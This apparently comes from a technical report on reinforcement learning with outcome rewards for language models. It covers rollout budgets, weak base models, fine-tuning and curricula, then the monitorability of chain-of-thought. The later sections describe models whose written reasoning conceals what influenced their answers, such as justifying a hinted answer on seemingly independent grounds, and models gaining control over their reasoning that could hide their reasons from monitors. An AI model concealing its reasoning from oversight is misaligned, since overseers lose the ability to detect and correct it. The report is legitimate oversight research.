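With groups of eight, if the first four rollouts fail, the estimated chance that any of the remaining four succeeds is 44%. This is below the 45% threshold, so the software moves on to another problem. In small experiments on a single GPU, this rule used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, with slightly lower accuracy. However, it often drops hard but solvable problems, because a problem that the model solves 10% of the time begins with four failures 66% of the time. Such problems are common. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout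 Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* that Llama-3.2-3B needed at least eight rollouts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the MATH training problems.

Cheng and colleagues found that, on problems Qwen2.5-7B solved at most 6.25% of the time, using 512 rollouts per problem led to lower final accuracy than using fewer. Much of the computation went to problems that stayed unsolved, and the model would have learned more from more frequent updates on the solvable ones.

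## Outcome training of less capable base models

Raising the token cap or sampling more rollouts helps only if the base model sometimes reaches a correct answer. Some models almost never do, and others occasionally succeed but still don't improve. Parameter count is a poor guide to which models will struggle. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to ten base models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score across six mathematics tests rose from 18.5% to 36.1%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B, which has five times as many parameters, rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

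A base model can be less capable in at least five ways, and one model may have several of these problems at once.

| What the model lacks | What goes wrong in training | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | Most groups have equal rewards, and the rest depend on rare successes | Easier problems, hints, partial credit |
| A habit of checking and backtracking | Accuracy levels off early | Examples of the habit, further pre-training |
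| The ability to finish | Rollouts reach the cap without an answer | Fine-tuning on finished examples, penalties for overlong rollouts |
| The required answer format | Correct answers lose reward | Simpler prompts, looser answer checking |
| Variety | Rollouts are nearly identical, so there is little to compare | Less fine-tuning beforehand |

### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng and colleagues used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and rewarded only correct answers. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, at a difficulty matched to its ability. None had supervised fine-tuning first. The table shows the average over the six tests and the score on 500 MATH problems.

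| Base model | Average before | Average after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 29.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
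| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2% | 56.8% | 65.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 82.4% |

Every model improved, but some of the gain may come from better presentation, since base models often fail to stop after answering. Mistral-7B improved mainly on GSM8K, from 21.2% to 75.0%. Its responses also grew longer, but many reached the length limit and contained gibberish in several languages.

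The weakest models needed easy problems. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the harder levels of MATH, its responses grew much longer, its accuracy did not improve, and the run collapsed. If the model solved every problem 4.2% of the time, its average on the MATH test, 71% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain no correct answer. At its GSM8K rate of 21.2%, only 15% would. A lack of reward alone would leave the model unchanged, so something else must have made the responses longer. The cause may be noise from the few groups with a single lucky success, which gets an advantage of 2.65. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when trained on the hard problems and worst when trained on the easy ones.

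A strict format rule also caused a collapse. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its answer in a LaTeX box, so a correct answer outside the box scored below a wrong answer inside it. Llama-3.1-8B seldom followed the format at first, and its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy declined later in training.

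### Whether the model already checks its work

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and were trained the same way, with 250 steps of PPO and four rollouts per problem. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

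As Qwen's accuracy rose, it also verified and backtracked more often. Even before training, it did both more than Llama, which rarely did either at any stage. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also seldom backtracked, so larger size does not guarantee frequent backtracking.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues then changed the habit directly. They fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate chosen behaviors, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples of backtracking, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. With empty chains of thought, or chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones, its score stayed at 30% to 35%. Examples that showed the right behaviors but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. This is strong evidence that the habit mattered more than extra tokens or correct examples,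 at least in a puzzle that suits trial and error.

Such examples teach the habit within one kind of task. To teach it more generally, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on mathematical web pages filtered to contain more of these behaviors. Llama's later improvement on Countdown matched Qwen's. *OctoThinker* (2025) did this on a larger scale, training Llama models on 200 billion tokens and then on 20 billion more that emphasized worked reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the gap with Qwen was narrower, but this approach takes far more computation than a short round of fine-tuning. Long worked solutions also made the models wordier and reinforcement learning less stable.

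Outcome training can also teach a model to verify or backtrack when it rarely did so before. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, the share of Mistral-Small-24B's responses that did either rose from almost zero to about half, without any examples. The behavior probably has to occur in some successful rollouts before outcome training can reinforce it, but it doesn't have to be common.

### Rollouts that never finish

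In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among given options and assign each a probability. This training damaged the models' ability to reason in writing. When prompted to reason, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote little or nothing on about 40% of questions, and the 9-billion-parameter model reached the length limit on about 70%. Fine-tuning on 4,000 to 21,000 reasoning examples per model only partly repaired this, so they then used reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of reinforcement learning under a limit of 4,096 tokens.

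| Model size | Finished before | Finished after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 89.5% | 99.3% | 1,140 | 722 |
| 9 billion | 45.9% | 93.9% | 2,494 | 868 |
| 27 billion | 97.2% | 97.4% | 313 | 303 |

The middle model finished least often. These figures do not isolate the effect of size, because the 27-billion-parameter model was also trained on fewer and different examples in its first stage.

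The reward measured how much the reasoning improved the probabilities, minus 0.0001 for each token beyond 3,072, so it was not a plain outcome reward. Reasoning that ran to the token limit lost about 0.10. On ordinary test questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 80.4% before training and 80.5% after. On a harder test of computational decisions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions where the model's reasoning had previously run out of tokens. It fell by 3.4 points on questions where the reasoning had previously finished after 2,048 to 4,095 tokens, so the penalty also discouraged some useful long reasoning.

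Training a model to imitate long solutions can itself cause it to run out of tokens before finishing. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 525 worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens. With 256 tokens for thinking and 512 for the answer, 75% of its responses to GSM8K problems reached the limit unfinished. They then applied GRPO with a reward that favored short correct answers and penalized unfinished ones. Across five budgets, the model used 41.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. However, the fine-tuned model had already been about as accurate as the final one when given a limit of 32,000 tokens, so reinforcement learning mainly taught it to reach its answers within the budget.

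In Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, a model that could finish lost the ability during training. The starting point was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already had reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct answer was

reward = 1 + 0.1 × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

where the longest and shortest lengths come from the correct answers in the same group. Wrong answers scored 0. At first, responses became nearly half as long and slightly more accurate. After about 300 steps, their length shot up to the 8,000-token cap, the gradient was no longer a valid number, and the run collapsed.

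An intermediate stage of supervised fine-tuning fixed the problem. It used 40,000 solutions in a terse symbolic notation, with steps such as "SOLVE1: w = 70 / 5.5", and reinforcement learning from the resulting checkpoint stayed stable. Each cell in the table shows accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 36%, 7,049 | 86%, 1,841 |
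| Reinforcement learning directly | 33%, 4,379 | 83%, 504 |
| Symbolic fine-tuning only | 1%, 126 | 40%, 97 |
| Symbolic fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 24%, 1,307 | 81%, 424 |

The fine-tuning lowered accuracy by an average of 35.5 points, and reinforcement learning recovered most of that loss. The direct run scored higher on both tests but used more tokens, though its figures presumably come from a checkpoint before the collapse. The two runs also had different caps, 8,000 tokens for the direct run and 2,000 for the run after symbolic fine-tuning. When Tanmay and colleagues raised the cap to 4,000 or 8,000 after the symbolic fine-tuning, the model returned to verbose reasoning and sometimes collapsed, so the lower cap helped prevent both problems.

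### How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning essential when a model does not know the task or cannot produce enough correct samples. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), for example, direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct often collapsed because training overamplified the special tokens that mark tool calls. The model eventually produced mostly a token that opens a tool call, followed immediately by one that ends the turn. Fine-tuning it on tool-use examples first made training smooth. Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed occasionally after the same fine-tuning, though it performed much better before collapsing.

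Too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also do harm. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared checkpoints taken before reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Entropy | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly trained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
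| After 2 passes through the data | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| After 32 passes | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

The last checkpoint had the highest accuracy on one try, the usual measure, but it gained much less from reinforcement learning than the 2-pass checkpoint, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Its entropy corresponds to an average of only about 1.02 options per token, so its rollouts differ less and give GRPO less to compare. Its parameters also changed less despite larger gradients, possibly because successive updates partly canceled each other out.

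This experiment shows weaker gains, not a collapse as defined here. Cheng and colleagues' tool-use runs did collapse, both from the least fine-tuned checkpoint and from the most fine-tuned one. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a milder version with a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless signal problems, where starting from the last fine-tuning checkpoint gave noticeably lower final accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

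Low entropy cannot explain every case. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on either 9,484 or 79,836 worked solutions before applying the same reinforcement learning. The larger set gave better accuracy and entropy before reinforcement learning, but afterward the model averaged 65.9% with the larger set and 67.2% with the smaller one. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning fitted noise after training on the larger set, although the 1.3-point gap could also be chance.

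The content of the examples matters as well. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions before reinforcement learning. The model scored higher at first but peaked lower than it did without fine-tuning, and 500 steps of fine-tuning hurt more than 100. It also checked its work less often. The short solutions taught it to go straight to the answer, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' examples taught Llama to backtrack. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning therefore seems to help when it teaches the model something it lacks, and to hurt when it continues long after that or teaches a habit that limits later exploration.

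Liu and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning measures do not identify the best checkpoint, so developers often have to launch reinforcement learning from several. Their cheaper alternative repairs an overtrained checkpoint by averaging its parameters with those of the original model:

new parameters = α × overtrained + (1 − α) × original

With α = 0.5, the repair first halves every change made by fine-tuning. It then returns the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their original values. The repaired checkpoint improved more under reinforcement learning and did better on unfamiliar tasks than the 2-pass checkpoint.

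### Building long problems from short ones

If a model can solve short problems but not long ones, training can start with short problems and join them into longer ones. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) joins GSM8K problems so that each answer determines a number in the next problem. In one example, a babysitter earns $10, which sets the price of a wallet in the second problem at $100. The buyer needs $5 more, so a letter in the third problem has 5 pages, and the final answer is that its writer produces 1,040 pages a year. The verifier checks only this final answer.

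Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of pairs, but it solved 35.1%. Keeping track of intermediate results is apparently a separate skill that practice on single problems does little to improve. The table compares training methods, with equal computation for the three alternatives to the curriculum.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
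|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| One length at a time, from 1 to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum works because each stage raises the success rate at the next. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the model more correct rollouts to learn from in the next stage.

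Motwani and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model. With an outcome reward, an update's signal-to-noise ratio grows with N × s, where N is the number of rollouts and s is the chance that the whole chain is correct. If the model gets each step right half the time, s is 3% for 5 steps and 0.1% for 10, so the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with chain length. With a curriculum, the model masters each step before the next is added, and the number needed per update grows only linearly. The proof assumes that each depth has its own parameters and that the model does not forget earlier steps, neither of which holds exactly in a real network.

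The skill carried over to other tests. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. Composed problems need no new labels, but their answers must be usable as inputs to other problems, which makes the method harder to apply to proofs or open-ended coding.

### Hints and credit for partial progress

Some hard problems cannot be broken into easier ones that the developer already has. If a reference solution exists, training can use part of it as a hint. Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) puts the beginning of the solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue from there. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the problem about 0.1% of the time on its own, but about 6% of the time when given the first six steps. The main risk is that the skill will not transfer to prompts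 without hints.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward rather than the prompt. A language model extracts intermediate results, called reasoning points, from a reference solution, and a judge model counts how many of them a rollout has reached. Each segment of the rollout is rewarded for the new points it reaches, as a fraction of the total. For example, if there are five points, including the final answer, and a rollout has reached 2, 2, 3 and 3 of them by the end of its four successive segments, the segment rewards are 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0. The model can therefore still learn from a failed rollout, and the productive segments get more credit than the others.

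Partial credit could favor a rollout that collects many intermediate results over one that solves the problem another way. To prevent this, a rollout that reaches the final answer gets credit for every intermediate result. Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same optimal policies as an outcome reward, provided some policy always solves the problem.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length, each run using 400 million tokens.

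| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Process reward | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Reasoning points, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On short problems, the outcome reward did slightly better and needed no judge. On longer problems, where correct answers were rare, reasoning points helped. The process reward, which scored whether each segment was logically consistent, did not help on the longer problems, probably because a step can be consistent without bringing the model closer to the answer.

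In a harder test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on problems it had failed in all 16 preliminary attempts with 8,000 tokens. POPE improved on GRPO, and reasoning points did best. When the final test allowed 16,000 tokens, training with a cap of 4,000 tokens gave better results than training with a cap of 8,000. The model learned to guess early under the 8,000-token cap, where it had a small chance of reaching the answer. It never reached the answer within 4,000 tokens, so all its reward came from making progress.

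Both methods need a reference solution for every problem, and reasoning points also need a judge. The reference solutions came from Google's Gemini models, so both methods draw on a more capable model as well as on the learner's own attempts.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, usually by fine-tuning it on the stronger model's solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* compares distillation with direct reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model, fine-tuned instead on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, scored 72.6%. On a coding test, the scores were 40.2% with reinforcement learning and 57.2% with distillation.

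Distillation is therefore the better first step for a developer with access to a strong teacher. The comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher, which itself relied on reinforcement learning. It also does not test distillation followed by reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the small models described earlier.

Imitation can fail badly when the examples do not suit the model. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reference solutions to hard problems. This raised its accuracy on those problems from 15.6% to 21.0% but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 51.0% to 9.8%. Ordinary GRPO raised both, to 20.3% and 56.0%. The fine-tuned model had partly memorized solutions and lost much of its ability to work out solutions itself.

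### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Many of these remedies help the model produce its first successes. Some researchers go further and argue that outcome training can only amplify what the base model already does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training changes the probability only of text that the model itself samples.
2. A solution that the model never samples earns no reward.
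3. Training can therefore only shift probability toward solutions the base model already produces.
4. With enough attempts, the base model should be able to solve every problem that the trained model can.

The fourth statement can be tested using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

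Training can produce this pattern by narrowing the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. The trained model then has the higher average solve rate with one attempt per problem, 45% to 27.5%, but the base model has the higher rate with 64 attempts, 98% to 50%.

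Premise 1 is too strong because an update changes parameters that the model uses for all text. A model that learns to carry a number forward in chains of two problems can use that skill in unseen chains of six. Premise 2 holds for the problem being sampled, but "never" is hard to establish because almost any solution has some tiny probability. A base model that gets each of ten steps right 50% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. If training raises its reliability on each step to 90%, that chance rises to 35%.

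Most experiments that contradict Yue and colleagues trained models for longer or on different problems. *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Motwani and colleagues tested models on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training. With 128 attempts, the model trained on the curriculum was still well ahead of the original, while the one trained on ordinary GSM8K problems was not. The comparison between these two runs is the most informative because they started from the same instruction-tuned model but used different training problems.

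Zeng and colleagues found that the trained Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model for up to 128 attempts. Some of that gap may come from the base model's trouble finishing and presenting answers. In *TMS* (2026), accuracy with 100 attempts was 62.0% for a base model, 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.9% after GRPO. The base model's answers were the most varied of the three, so variety alone did not produce more solutions.

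Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 different guesses would include the right one about 13% of the time. Tests with many attempts can therefore overstate what a base model can solve, especially if its answers vary widely. They can also miss abilities that appear too rarely to show up in 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning probably does sometimes extend what a model can do in a practical number of attempts. But the evidence suggests that training on ordinary problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already solve, and that going further requires problems on which it already has some success. In 2026 runs by Cheng and colleagues, further sampling found solutions to problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed 128 times, which is consistent with this.

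## What outcome rewards and length limits do to the written reasoning

People read a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached an answer, and AI companies use monitors, usually other language models, to check it for signs of misbehavior. An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it does not directly train the model to write reasoning that is useful for either purpose.

Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, and causally important if changing it would change the answer. The table lists four ways a model could reach the correct answer to the square-root problem. In the last two, the prompt mentions that a professor got 1 as the answer.

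| What the model does | Legible | Faithful | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer, then writes a textbook derivation | Yes | No | No |
| Works out the answer in a private shorthand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopts the professor's answer at once, then admits it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Builds an argument toward the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, then answers from the argument | Yes | No | Yes |

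All four rollouts score 1. Training favors one of these habits over another only if it leads to correct answers more often. So training pushes the model to rely on its reasoning where that improves accuracy, but does not push it to mention the professor.

### Whether the model uses its reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure causal importance by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer immediately:

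CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is 0.18.

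CIR also depends on when the model settles on its answer. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 a tenth of the way through and the model spends the rest checking, CIR is only 0.04, although the early reasoning produced the answer. Cutting the checks would raise CIR without making the model rely more on its reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), comes closer to measuring legibility. The software deletes the final answer from the reasoning and has GPT-4o-mini work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A low average means the reasoning is too vague to determine an answer by itself. A high average is weaker evidence, because a text can point to an answer and still skip steps.

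Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of automatically checked tasks, including puzzles. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

To test whether the reasoning helped, they also trained the model to answer without any. The model that answered directly was about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, while the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one measure had ended high. This comparison is better evidence than CIR alone that some of the reasoning didn't contribute to the answers.

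Reasoning could have helped on some of those tasks if the model had known how to do it. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, leaving out the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on 64 examples had a CIR of about 0.4 and an SR of about 0.65, compared with 0.05 and less than 0.1 without fine-tuning. Accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any. On a matrix puzzle, the fine-tuned model wrote out each intermediate matrix instead of a vague plan.

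The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + SR, or outcome reward + CIR

Each addition kept accuracy at about the level of outcome-only training, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other too. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. Neither addition helped accuracy on tasks the model almost never solved. Neither rewards faithfulness, because a model could score well on both measures while arguing for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

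### The argument that length pressure hides reasons

Some researchers worry that length limits make reasoning harder to oversee. The argument has four premises:

1. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect an influence on the answer only if the text contains evidence of it.
2. Under length pressure, every extra sentence costs reward.
3. Admitting to an influence does not make the answer more accurate.
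4. Training therefore removes admissions before it removes useful steps.

If all four premises hold, shorter reasoning omits more of what influenced the answer. Premise 2 holds for a flat penalty, but a completion cap puts almost no pressure on answers far below it. Premise 4 is the weakest. Length training mostly uses mathematics problems, which contain no hints from professors, so there are few admissions to remove. Any effect on admissions has to carry over from learning to shorten mathematical reasoning. Removing an admission also saves only a sentence, whereas removing repeated checks can save thousands of tokens.

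Length alone does not determine how much a reader learns from written reasoning. "The professor got 1, so I answer 1" reveals the influence of the professor's answer in a few words, while 5,000 tokens of independent-looking algebra can conceal it. Still, a particular model's reasoning may reveal less when training shortens it.

### Side effects of a length penalty in Qwen3-4B

Two researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's length penalty. They then gave the models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a model switched to the hinted option, they counted its reasoning as faithful if it used the hint as a reason.

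Faithfulness rose as the penalty shortened the models' reasoning. Shorter answers explain only part of the increase, because the penalized models were also more faithful than the original at the same length. For the most heavily penalized Qwen checkpoint, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase unexplained.

Arora and Zanette had reached the opposite conclusion by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". That method counts "the professor thinks it is B, but I should reason independently" as faithful even if the model then answers B. The new experiment used a language model as judge, which counted the reasoning as faithful only if it presented the answer as depending on the hint. On Arora and Zanette's own models, the keyword search largely reproduced their result, but faithfulness rose with the penalty under the stricter test. Both findings can be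 right, because the penalized models mentioned the hint less often but more often presented their answer as depending on it. The keyword search is still relevant because a bare mention can alert a monitor. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the results considerably.

The penalty encouraged shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, the original Qwen model was right 94% of the time and the penalized model 84%. With about 100 attempts per model, this difference is suggestive but not conclusive. In half of its failures, the penalized model had checked paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. Prompting it to work step by step restored the original word-by-word method.

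On two code-editing tasks, the most compressed model often left out existing functions that it only had to copy. It included them when the researchers reordered the code so that a later function needed a real change. A judge reading the reasoning could not detect the omissions, so a model can become more open about hints without revealing a shortcut.

On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, all three models tested gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones. Overall compliance changed little, and in no consistent direction.

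### Three kinds of length pressure compared

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared Hou and colleagues' cap, the L1 target length and the group-relative penalty from *Kimi k1.5*. They used each method to train three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and tested L1 at three target lengths, for 15 settings in all.

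They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helps another model predict what the trained model will answer to a similar question:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictor's errors that the reasoning removes, so raising accuracy from 60% to 72% is a gain of 30%. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but not always because the text had lost information. In Qwen3-8B, the group-relative penalty shortened reasoning by 65%, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

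The models had usually become less consistent where the gain fell. The original Olmo3-7B nearly always predicted diabetes from a patient's glucose level and named glucose as the reason. After L1 training, its reasoning still emphasized glucose, but its answers followed glucose less reliably, and no explanation could have made them fully predictable. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

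Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a particular property of the model's behavior, such as whether a hint changed the answer. A common score, g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced ones it clears. Catching 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjust the first share for answers that would have matched the hint anyway.

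When the influence was a user's known views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When it was a misleading cue in a medical question, most models lost 0.1 or less, but the three with a 512-token target all lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Among responses that followed the cue, the share in which Qwen3-4B presented it as confirming its own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The share in which Qwen3-8B ignored the cue in its written reasoning rose from 6% to 40%.

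The loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on the final length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that moderate compression is mostly safe for detecting outside influences. Their tests did not cover agents on long tasks, where a monitor may have to find something less obvious than a planted cue.

### More training and longer caps

Monitorability changes during reinforcement learning even without a length penalty. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured it with g-mean² over 800 updates in Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In training on mathematics problems alone, g-mean² rose by 0.11 in the first 300 updates and then fell by 0.04. In training on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks, it rose by 0.15, then by another 0.09. The early figures use the best checkpoint from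 the first 300 updates, which exaggerates the early gains and understates the later ones.

A longer completion cap in training made the reasoning harder to monitor. The smaller model's average score was 0.36 after training with a cap of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although its accuracy was slightly higher with the longer caps. The score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model succeeded too rarely on the hard problems to settle into consistent patterns of reasoning.

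These gains may not mean that the models relied more on their reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the chain of thought when answering. A model could score well by openly repeating a hint it had already adopted, as in the third row of the first table. The researchers therefore also altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The results of this test agreed closely with the monitorability scores on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the agreement varied for the smaller model.

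### Reports on frontier models

OpenAI ran similar monitorability tests on its own models at several levels of reasoning effort. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability generally rises as models write longer reasoning. This does not contradict the result for training caps, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training.

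At most reasoning lengths, GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing. In several tests the gap largely closed when both models wrote long reasoning of similar length, but in two it remained. One of those two used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the opinion.

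Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task it can complete this way, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold. When Astra doesn't write out its reasoning, a monitor can use only its actions and final output. A monitor could learn more from these in Astra than in Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them.

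Reinforcement learning may also make a model better at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI tested this with instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra's control grew especially during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. In earlier models, OpenAI had found that control decreased after additional training. A model with more control could hide its reasons more easily, but these tests do not show that it does so unprompted.

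Astra and Sol differ in many ways besides length pressure, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. The experiments on small models isolate it, but those models probably depend more on written reasoning to get hard problems right, so the mild results may not carry over to a model that can leave the reasoning out.

OpenAI's researchers expect the decline to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes to stronger reasoning without a chain of thought. It also links reinforcement learning and training on model-written data to greater control over the chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can leave out its reasons may still usually write them down.
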